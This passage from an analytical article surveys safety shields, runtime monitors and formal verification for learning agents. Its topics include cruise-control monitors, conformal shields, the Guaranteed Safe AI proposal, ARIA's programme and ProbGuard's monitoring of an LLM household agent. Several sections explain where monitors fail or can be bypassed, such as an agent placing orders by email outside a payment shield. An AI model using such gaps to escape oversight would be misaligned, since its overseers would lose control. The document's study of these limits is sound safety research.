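The unshielded agent violated the specification in 63% of its training episodes. The agent with the permanent shield had no violations, which follows from the proof because the experiments used models with the correct transitions. The same result would not necessarily hold for a robot whose designers had to write the model by hand.

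The gradual method is more surprising, because the water tank's agent learned nothing about overflows while its shield was on. The program applied the shield with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0, so the agent experienced a few violations and their penalties while the shield still prevented most of the others. This may be acceptable where violations are not serious, but 27 crashes would be too many for most real vehicles.

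Shields also helped some agents learn. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With one, it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average, so it received a reward it could learn from. In the escape task, random moves led to the exit in 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, and the shield improved the trained agent only slightly. Even without a shield, risky moves in this task seldom led to a collision.

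Carr and colleagues also gave agents the belief support as extra information without restricting their actions. This sped up learning in some environments, but the agents still violated the specification. The belief support describes where the agent may be now, but avoiding the trap also requires working out where each action may lead.

The main obstacle to larger applications is the number of possible sets of states. A model with 37 states has about 137 billion non-empty sets, although most of them may never occur. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the model into overlapping parts and compute a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if every shield allows it. For a maze with 257 states, this reduced the computing time from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. In a pursuit task, the largest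 model they could solve in one piece within the time limit had 9,690 states, while the divided method solved one with 49,235.

Their theorem guarantees that no action allowed by the combined shield leads to a bad state, but not that the combined shield always allows an action. If the robot may be in either of two parts, one shield might allow only moves to the left and the other only moves to the right. The combined shield would then allow no action, which at least reveals the problem. The Pac-Man shield, by contrast, reported a risk of zero in the corridor with a ghost at each end.

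### States read from a camera

In all these experiments, the designers knew which observations each state could produce, but such a list isn't available for camera images. Instead, a neural network usually estimates the state from the image, and the shield looks up the allowed actions for that estimate. If the network estimates that an aircraft is in the middle of a taxiway when it is near the left edge, the shield may allow a left turn that takes the aircraft onto the grass.

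*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the single estimate with a set of possible states. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares the network's past estimates with the true states to make each set just large enough to include the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If the set contains both "middle" and "left edge", the shield blocks the turn to the left. The paper illustrates the method with an experimental system that guides aircraft on taxiways. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem with POMDPs whose probabilities are given as intervals.

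The sets resemble the belief supports of Carr and colleagues, but they can sometimes omit the true state. If the chosen probability is 95% and an aircraft takes 100 images, about five of the resulting sets should omit its true position. Many of these errors will be harmless, because the action may still be safe in the true state. But the conformal shield's guarantee is local, meaning that it applies to each decision separately. The paper also proves a bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, but only for agents that perceive their state perfectly.

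Conformal prediction also assumes that new images come from the same conditions as the images used to choose the size of the sets. Even then, the standard method guarantees the chosen probability only as an average over all conditions, which can hide differences between them, as with the wet and dry roads. Suppose the sets include the aircraft's true position 98% of the time by day and 68% at night, and one image in ten is taken at night. The sets then meet a 95% guarantee on average, but almost one in three of the night sets omits the true position.

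## Cruise control: when the environment departs from the verified model

Some errors in a model are never discovered, but others show up when the environment does something the model rules out. In the tank example, the reading jumped by 3 litres in a second, and a literal version of the shield then allowed every action. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, study what a learning agent should do after the environment departs from the model. Their example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to that of the car in front. The agent drives the rear car and must never hit the lead car, but it should not fall far behind either.

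### When the rear car may close the gap

The model tracks the gap d between the cars and the closing speed w, at which the gap shrinks. At least once every T seconds, the agent picks one of three actions. Braking lowers the closing speed at a rate of A, and accelerating raises it at a rate of B. The third action leaves it unchanged and is available only when both cars are equally fast. Between decisions the cars move according to differential equations, so the model needs no grid or probabilities.

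The controller always permits braking. It permits accelerating only if

d − wT − BT²/2 ≥ (w + BT)² / (2A).

The left side is the gap that remains after T seconds of acceleration. The right side is the distance the rear car then needs to bring the closing speed to zero. Fulton and Platzer verify such models with KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. If the rear car starts with d ≥ w²/(2A) and takes only permitted actions, it never hits the lead car.

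Suppose the gap is 10 metres, the closing speed is 4 m/s, A is 4 m/s², B is 2 m/s² and T is one second. (The numbers for the two cars are not from the papers.) After a second of acceleration, the gap is 5 metres and the closing speed is 6 m/s. Braking then takes 6² / (2 · 4) = 4.5 metres, so the condition holds with half a metre to spare.

The model has no separate variable for what the lead car does, so only the agent's choice changes the closing speed. This is correct only if the lead car keeps a constant speed. If the lead car starts braking at 2 m/s² at the same time as the rear car, the closing speed falls by 2 m/s each second instead of 4. The rear car then needs 9 metres to match the lead car's speed but has only 5, so it hits the lead car one second later at a closing speed of 4 m/s.

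### Checking each transition

Fulton and Platzer use two runtime monitors, which are formulas that a computer evaluates while the car is driving. The controller monitor tests whether the model permits an action in the present state. The model monitor looks back at the last step and tests whether the model can explain it. If the closing speed changed at rate a for t seconds, the new values must satisfy

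w′ = w + at and d′ = d − wt − at²/2, with t between 0 and T.

Mitsch and Platzer's *ModelPlex* (2016) gives a method for deriving such formulas from a verified model and proves that they are correct. The monitors check whether the safety proof still applies to the real car. Where it does not, the guarantee no longer holds. Measured values rarely satisfy exact equations. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that the method also extends to systems that a monitor can observe only partially.

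In the example, the model predicts a gap of 1 metre and a closing speed of 2 m/s one second after the rear car begins to brake. The monitor measures a gap of zero and a closing speed of 4 m/s, so it raises the alarm at the moment of collision. More frequent checks would trigger the alarm sooner, but no monitor can report a mismatch before it happens.

### Letting the learner depart from the proved controller

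The 2018 method, called justified speculative control, runs the model monitor before every decision. If the last step fits the model, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor permits. Otherwise, it may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never violates safety, even during learning, as long as the environment fits the model.

One argument for releasing the agent is that a refuted model may forbid the right action. On ice, full braking may lock the wheels, so the closing speed falls more slowly than the model predicts. A controller that still permits only full braking would keep the wheels locked, but a learner could try braking more gently. Fulton and Platzer also point out that mismatches are inevitable in open environments and that reinforcement learning can work without an accurate model.

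The objection is that the method constrains the agent least when least is known. A mismatch shows that the model is wrong somewhere, but its prohibitions may still be sound. When the lead car brakes unexpectedly, accelerating is even more dangerous than before, yet that is when the method permits it. The agent needs repeated trials to learn a better response, and the rear car may have only one second. Like the tank's agent, the cruise-control agent has little experience of the forbidden actions.

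The guarantee does not return when the observations fit the model again. At a gap of 8 metres and a closing speed of 7 m/s, the rear car needs 6.1 metres to avoid a collision by braking, so it can brake in time. If the lead car brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its speed, the gap falls to 2 metres and the closing speed to 5 m/s. The rear car now needs 3.1 metres, so the cars collide even though every later observation fits the model and the controller permits only braking.

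### The 2018 experiments

Fulton and Platzer trained Q-learning agents with and without the monitors in a simulation based on Loos, Platzer and Nistor's *Adaptive Cruise Control*, an earlier verified design. They tested each learned policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out states where even full braking could not prevent a crash. In a second environment, the gap had a 5% chance of shrinking by an extra 2 units, which the model excludes. The table shows the outcomes after 100,000 training steps.

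| Environment | Agent | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Fits the model | without | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random shifts | with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random shifts | without | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The zero in the first row follows from the proof. The monitored agent lost the lead car from 96% of the starting states, so it had learned to be safe but not to follow the car. According to the paper's text, the monitored agent fell behind less often than the ordinary agent, but the paper's table shows that it fell behind more than five times as often.

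Fulton and Platzer attribute all five crashes in the third row to the injected faults. This low count is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because the ordinary agent crashed from 82% of the starting states even when the model was correct. Almost any use of the proved controller would have compared well with it. The paper does not compare the method with an agent that keeps obeying the controller, or simply brakes, after a mismatch, which would be needed to test the proposal itself.

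The paper compares the method with a variant that rewards the agent, after a mismatch, for returning to states that the model describes. At perturbation levels of 5%, 25% and 50%, the variant crashed from 2, 16 and 34 starting states, compared with 3, 18 and 41 for the original. Each setting has only one count, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

### Several candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes how to keep the agent constrained while the right model is unknown. The designers prepare a finite set of candidate models, each with its own controller and safety proof. They can produce these models by modifying a verified model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance to the equations of motion or making a stationary obstacle move in a circle. They can also derive linear equations from records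 of earlier runs.

While the system runs, the program discards every candidate that is inconsistent with the latest transition. It allows an action only if the action is safe in all the remaining candidates. For the two cars, suppose the designers don't know whether the pedals have their full effect (p = 1) or only half (p = 0.5). The gap is again 10 metres and the closing speed 4 m/s.

| Candidate | Gap needed before accelerating | Prediction after one second of braking |
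|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 9.5 m | gap 8 m, closing speed 0 |
| p = 0.5 | 10.75 m | gap 7 m, closing speed 2 m/s |

The second candidate model forbids accelerating, so the shield blocks acceleration. If the car brakes for a second and the gap is then 8 metres, the program discards that model. From then on, a gap of 9.5 metres is enough at this closing speed. The constraints loosen here because a cautious model has failed and another still fits the data, whereas the 2018 method relaxed them when its only model failed.

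Fulton and Platzer prove that this procedure never violates safety if one of the initial candidates is accurate, because the program never discards that candidate and allows only actions that are safe in it. A wrong model that fits all the data so far may reduce the reward, but it cannot make the agent unsafe while the accurate one is in the set.

To reduce that loss, the agent can favour actions for which the candidates predict different outcomes. If it does so with a fixed positive probability, it eventually discards every wrong candidate, provided that for each one, every state has an action that rules it out and is safe under all the candidates. Without this condition, a badly chosen experiment can make it impossible to ever identify the true model. In the paper's counterexample, the agent can set a quantity x to 0 or 1 only once, and x then grows at a rate of 0, 5 or x. If the true rate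 is 0 and the agent picks x = 0, it rules out the rate of 5. The other two candidates both predict that x stays at 0, so no later observation can separate them. Picking x = 1 would have distinguished all three.

The main experiment used cruise control with an unknown factor like p, drawn at random for each episode. Over 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps, the new method had no safety violations, 204 fewer crashes than the 2018 method, and a higher total reward. The designers had given the new method candidate models of the right form, so the result confirms its advantage only under the theorem's main assumption. In another simulation, a car first crossed an intersection and then met a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The program restored the full set of candidates when the second task began, because a model refuted at the intersection might be correct at the crosswalk.

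### When the true model is missing

If the true factor is 0.3, a second of braking leaves a gap of 6.6 metres and a closing speed of 2.8 m/s. This contradicts both candidates, so the set becomes empty. An action is allowed if it is safe in every remaining candidate, and when none remain, every action passes this test. Followed literally, the published algorithm therefore leaves the agent unconstrained, as the 2018 method did. The safety theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that at least one candidate is accurate.

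A missing model can also go unnoticed. Every use of the brakes tests their strength, but steady driving does not test whether the lead car might brake. Suppose one candidate model has the lead car hold its speed, while another lets it slow down by up to 2 m/s². Every observation that fits the first also fits the second, so a hundred hours of steady traffic cannot rule out the second, more cautious model. With both in the set, the rear car may accelerate in the earlier situation only if the gap is at least 22 metres, instead of 9.5. If the designers leave out the cautious model, observations will fit the other one until the lead car brakes.

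### When a fallback is safe

A designer can respond to an empty set, or to any mismatch, with a fixed emergency action. Mitsch and Platzer propose this for their monitors and ask how much safety margin such an action needs. For the cruise control, 22 metres is enough for braking to prevent a collision even if the lead car slows by 2 m/s² throughout, so the alarm can safely come a second late. At 9.5 metres, braking may not prevent a collision.

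No action is always safe. Braking, for example, is safe only if the brakes work, there is enough room, and the car behind stops too. But a fallback can rely on fewer assumptions than the rest of the controller, and it remains safe when the environment departs from the model if those assumptions still hold. The system must also be able to stay in the state the fallback leaves it in. A warehouse truck can usually stand still in an empty corridor, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Mitsch and Platzer distinguish guaranteed safety from a best effort. When certain constraints are unavailable, their monitors detect deviations only at the sampling points, and the emergency action can reduce the danger but is not guaranteed to remove it.

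### Which unknowns a shield can learn

A finite list of candidates describes an unknown brake or slope only coarsely. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with bounds that tighten as the agent gathers measurements. Experts prove once, before the system runs, that the controller is safe for all values within the bounds.

In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point. If the driver commands an acceleration u, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, with θ and φ unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. With a maximum braking command of B, it can then count on a deceleration of at least

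b = (lower bound on θ) · B − (upper bound on φ),

so a train at speed v needs at most v²/(2b) to stop. Suppose v is 20 m/s, B is 1 m/s² and the initial bounds are 0.6 and 0.1. The stopping distance is then 400 metres. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, it drops to 235 metres, and the train may brake later. (These numbers are illustrative.)

The unknown can also be a function, such as the effect of the track's slope at each position. If this effect changes by at most k per metre, a measurement at one position bounds its possible values nearby. Averaging 25 equally weighted measurements reduces the allowance for noise to a fifth, but more distant measurements are less informative about the effect at the present position. The agent can learn how many measurements to combine.

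Each statistical bound has a small probability of being wrong, which the program deducts from a total fixed in advance. This total resembles the confidence level for sampled data, not the violation budget. Once it is used up, the bounds stop changing and the shield continues to use them. The rule for choosing measurements must not depend on their values, because an agent that kept only favourable readings would get overly optimistic bounds. For the same reason, the program does not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

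Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations with three random seeds per setting. They compared it with two agents that received similar estimates of the unknowns, one without a shield and one with a shield that had fixed bounds.

| Task | Training crashes without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with the adaptive shield | Reward with fixed bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
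| Train, irregular tracks and accurate sensors | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train, regular tracks and noisy sensors | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither shielded agent ever crashed. The adaptive shield recovered much of the reward lost under fixed bounds. In the bridge task, the robot could not succeed with fixed bounds because it could never establish where it was safe to cross. Adaptive bounds let it learn to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. The aircraft task resembles a choice between two candidate models, in which the other aircraft either follows the rules of a standard collision-avoidance system or may do anything. Once the agent has identified the other aircraft as compliant, it can make a gentler manoeuvre.

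The shield learns the values of unknowns in equations of motion that experts must supply. The experts must also supply the distribution of the measurement noise and correct initial bounds, and for the slopes, k and a limit on the slope's effect anywhere on the track. Every transition of the real system must fit the equations for some fixed values of the unknowns. Unlike the 2018 algorithm, this one does not check that requirement.

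Worn brakes would violate this assumption. Suppose the true value of θ is 0.9 while the shield learns its bounds, and later falls to 0.6. The shield replaces a bound only with a tighter one, so it still calculates that the train will stop within 235 metres. With φ at 0.05, the train needs about 364 metres and may pass its stopping point by almost 130 metres.

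## AI agents in open environments: the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

The train's shield had to learn only a few unknowns because experts supplied the equations of motion. Nobody has such equations for an AI agent that writes software, screens orders for DNA or advises patients. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide guarantees of this kind, because testing alone relies on conditions staying the same. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But that estimate may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, as they may.

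### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Each of the proposal's three parts has a counterpart in a shield.

| Part | What it does | Counterpart in a shield |
|---|---|---|
| World model | describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world | safety-relevant fragment |
| Safety specification | defines which effects are acceptable | safety specification and threshold |
| Verifier | proves, or bounds the probability, that the system meets the specification in the world model | model checking |

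The world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little. The water tank's abstraction had to meet the same requirement. How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system, so it does not have to be complete. Jansen and colleagues relied on the same idea when they left the dots out of their model of Pac-Man.

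A verifier can check each output before it takes effect, as a shield does, or check the whole AI system before deployment. If it checks only outputs, the AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands. Checking the whole system avoids the trade-off that Heck and colleagues proved for shields, but only for the policy that the verifier has checked.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked.

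| Part | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | none | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | none | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want in any context |
| Verifier | no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read and check |

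A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. On these scales, the water tank's shield has roughly a level 3 world model, a level 3 specification and a level 9 verifier. The verifier gives a sound bound but not necessarily a readable proof. The tank can overflow once the stronger pump is installed, even though the verifier's level stays the same, because a better proof cannot make up for a worse world model.

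### Uncertainty about the model

The proposal allows for two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is expressed as probabilities over several possible models. Knightian uncertainty applies where there is no basis for such probabilities, so the model lists the possibilities and the verifier must check them all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the second approach for human behaviour. The verifier then treats people as an opponent who may do anything on the list, much as the tank's shield treated the water.

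They also give a simple formula for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For an ε of 0.001, this is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The paper suggests limiting how long a system may run before the verifier has to approve it again.

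The formula is reliable only if the estimate of ε is accurate, and ε may depend on what the agent does. The driving agent that learned to prefer wet roads spent more of its time where its model was wrong. An ε measured under one policy may therefore be too low for another.

### Objections to the general proposal

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the position paper, identifies two critiques as the most substantive: Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

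The most basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could show that its design had no logical errors for any permitted input, but the proof did not cover defective transistors or the descent through the atmosphere.

Biology is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe, among other applications, an AI system that rejects orders for DNA sequences that could harm human health. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, and a human body has trillions of more complicated ones. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge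 that even knowing the physical laws perfectly would not be enough, because a molecule's effect also depends on the initial state of the cells.

They have three replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly.
- An AI system that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.
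- Every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The second reply is the weakest. To carry out a plan, an AI system needs to predict the results of one course of action well enough to succeed, whereas a safety proof has to cover every relevant side effect of whatever the verifier approves. The system's knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can audit, and according to the paper, models of people may have to trade accuracy against interpretability. The third reply is correct, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

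Including more uncertainty in the model does not always help either. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model in which people may react to a message in any way would be sound, but a chatbot could then say almost nothing, since somebody might respond to any answer by doing harm. The tank example had the same problem when its abstraction allowed the valve to stick at any moment. A useful model has to exclude some reactions, and people may still react in one of the excluded ways.

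Harm is also hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context, so a rule against false images would not prevent all deception. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague and that measurable substitutes for it may fail once a capable system optimizes for them. They suggest using several specifications, learning them from data, or choosing conditions that are stricter than safety requires. Learning specifications is difficult because most kinds of data fit more than one account of what people want.

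Another objection concerns effects that the model leaves out. A program may satisfy its specification and still send a harmless-looking request that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose verifying the hardware as well, down to sensors and memory chips. This closes known gaps, but a proof still covers only the physical effects included in its model.

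Martinez Suñe argues that the proposal does not depend on a failure rate of 0%, because a specification may set an acceptable probability of harm. The paper's definition supports him, although critics sometimes describe the proposal as a promise that nothing will ever go wrong. But a probabilistic guarantee requires a more detailed model. The water tank's shield needed only the list of possible transitions, whereas a bound of 1% on the probability of harm also requires the probabilities of those transitions, or at least reliable limits on them.

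### Tasks with a narrow interface

The proposal is more convincing for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples that need neither a complex specification nor a complex world model, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the correct credentials, or a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the synthesizer has a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the proof has to show only that the machine never produces anything on the list, which requires a model of the machine but not of the human body.

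The fragment can be small, as in this example, which is not from the paper. A company lets an AI agent pay suppliers, but only through a program that accepts payments to approved accounts, up to a total of £10,000 a day. The shield needs the list of accounts and the amount already paid today, which has 10,001 possible values if payments are in whole pounds. It does not need to model the suppliers, the market or the agent's reasons. All situations with the same list and total are equivalent under this rule, so the fragment meets the condition for merging states. The payment program also determines which transitions are possible, so nobody has to estimate them.

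The objection that the world is too complex is weak here, because the rule covers only what the program does. Defining harm is still a problem, though a milder one. The agent could spend £9,000 on worthless goods from an approved supplier without breaking the rule, just as the tank's agent could wear out the valve when the designers had forgotten to protect it.

Unmodelled effects are the most serious objection to the narrow claim. If the agent can also send emails, it may order goods worth £50,000 from a supplier who treats the email as binding. The company then owes the money, although the shield has correctly enforced the payment limit. The designers can remove the agent's access to email or add orders to the model, but they cannot learn from the proof that they need to, because it rests on the assumption that the agent's interface to the world is narrow.

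Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to develop verified software but does not think this can replace work on AI safety. He considers it uncompetitive to build such tools instead of generally capable AI. He accepts that narrow guarantees are possible but disputes how much they would achieve. The comment about human psychology raises the related question of what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used the most capable systems only for tasks that a verifier can check.

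### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, created the £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme to put the proposal into practice. The programme aimed to achieve quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems and to build consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for this purpose. Dalrymple, who directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He said the leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections in infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic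 control.

The programme's revised plan followed in May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for specialized AI to tools for formal modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects' targets include software for containing AI agents.

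Neither document gives the difficulty of modelling the world as a reason for the change, but the programme now starts in the area where even its critics expect formal methods to be useful. Earlier research had shown that verified software can withstand determined attacks, for example on a helicopter. The proofs took a great deal of work, which AI may reduce. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later goals. For scientific models of climate, epidemics or the economy, Ammann writes that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, which would be a much weaker result because a consistent model can still be wrong.

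The revised plan also takes up some of the critics' concerns. As AI produces more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She lists as an open problem how the recipient of a proof can know that it applies to the system in front of them. The programme also includes tools that check at run time whether observations still fit the model. Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional, but it depends on the model, and a monitor can reveal when the model no longer fits, as it did for the cruise control.

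### A learned risk model for a household agent

Many language-model agents work in settings for which nobody has written a model. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), previously called Pro2Guard, learns one from records of what an agent has done. One of its examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

Domain experts define what counts as unsafe and choose the predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the situation. The kitchen rule uses three: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state, so there are at most eight. The experts also rule out impossible transitions. The program then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another and estimates each probability as

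(observed transitions from i to j + 1) / (visits to i + possible next states of i).

Adding 1 to each transition's count keeps the program from giving a possible transition a probability of zero merely because it is missing from the data. If the agent visited a state 30 times and never took one of its four possible transitions, that transition still gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%.

The result is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without a choice of actions. At each step, a model checker calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its present state onward. If this probability is below a limit θ, such as 0.9, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The agent can still carry out the dangerous action after a warning, so ProbGuard is not a shield when it only warns.

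ProbGuard's Markov chain also describes one particular agent, whereas a shield's model applies to any policy. The chain's probabilities reflect both the consequences of actions and how the agent tends to choose them. They may be wrong if the language model or its instructions change, or even if a warning succeeds in changing the agent's behavior, because ProbGuard does not update the chain while the agent is running.

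Wang and colleagues tested the household agent, which used the language model GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task to learn each chain.

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

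Stopping the agent at a θ of 0.9 prevented most unsafe outcomes but also most of the useful work. Warnings preserved about 80% of the completed tasks and reduced unsafe outcomes by about two thirds. But 14% of outcomes were still unsafe, more than the 10% limit a θ of 0.9 might suggest, because the threshold determines when ProbGuard intervenes and doesn't cap how often the agent breaks the rule.

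They also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car whose software does not use a language model. It warned before every violation in seven scenarios. At a θ of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe runs, but its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds and was less than a second in three scenarios. The longest average, 38.66 seconds, required a θ of 0.7, at which the false-alarm rate in safe runs was 100%. At 0.5, the rate was 75%.

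With enough data, the method can guarantee with high confidence that the estimated probability of staying safe is close to the true one. Wang and colleagues calculate that an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household chains, and between 185 and 1,016 for the driving chains. They used only 30, so the tested chains have no such guarantee. Even with this guarantee, the true probability could be 0.8 when the estimate is 0.9.

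More runs would also not correct a poor choice of predicates. The household agent is in the same state one minute and nine minutes after leaving the kitchen: the stove is on, the agent is away, and the limit has not passed. The chain therefore predicts the same risk at both times, although the agent has much less time to return after nine minutes. The driving version avoids this problem for traffic rules with a deadline by including a countdown in the state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover errors from an inadequate choice of states, so its value depends on whether the experts have included everything that affects the risk.
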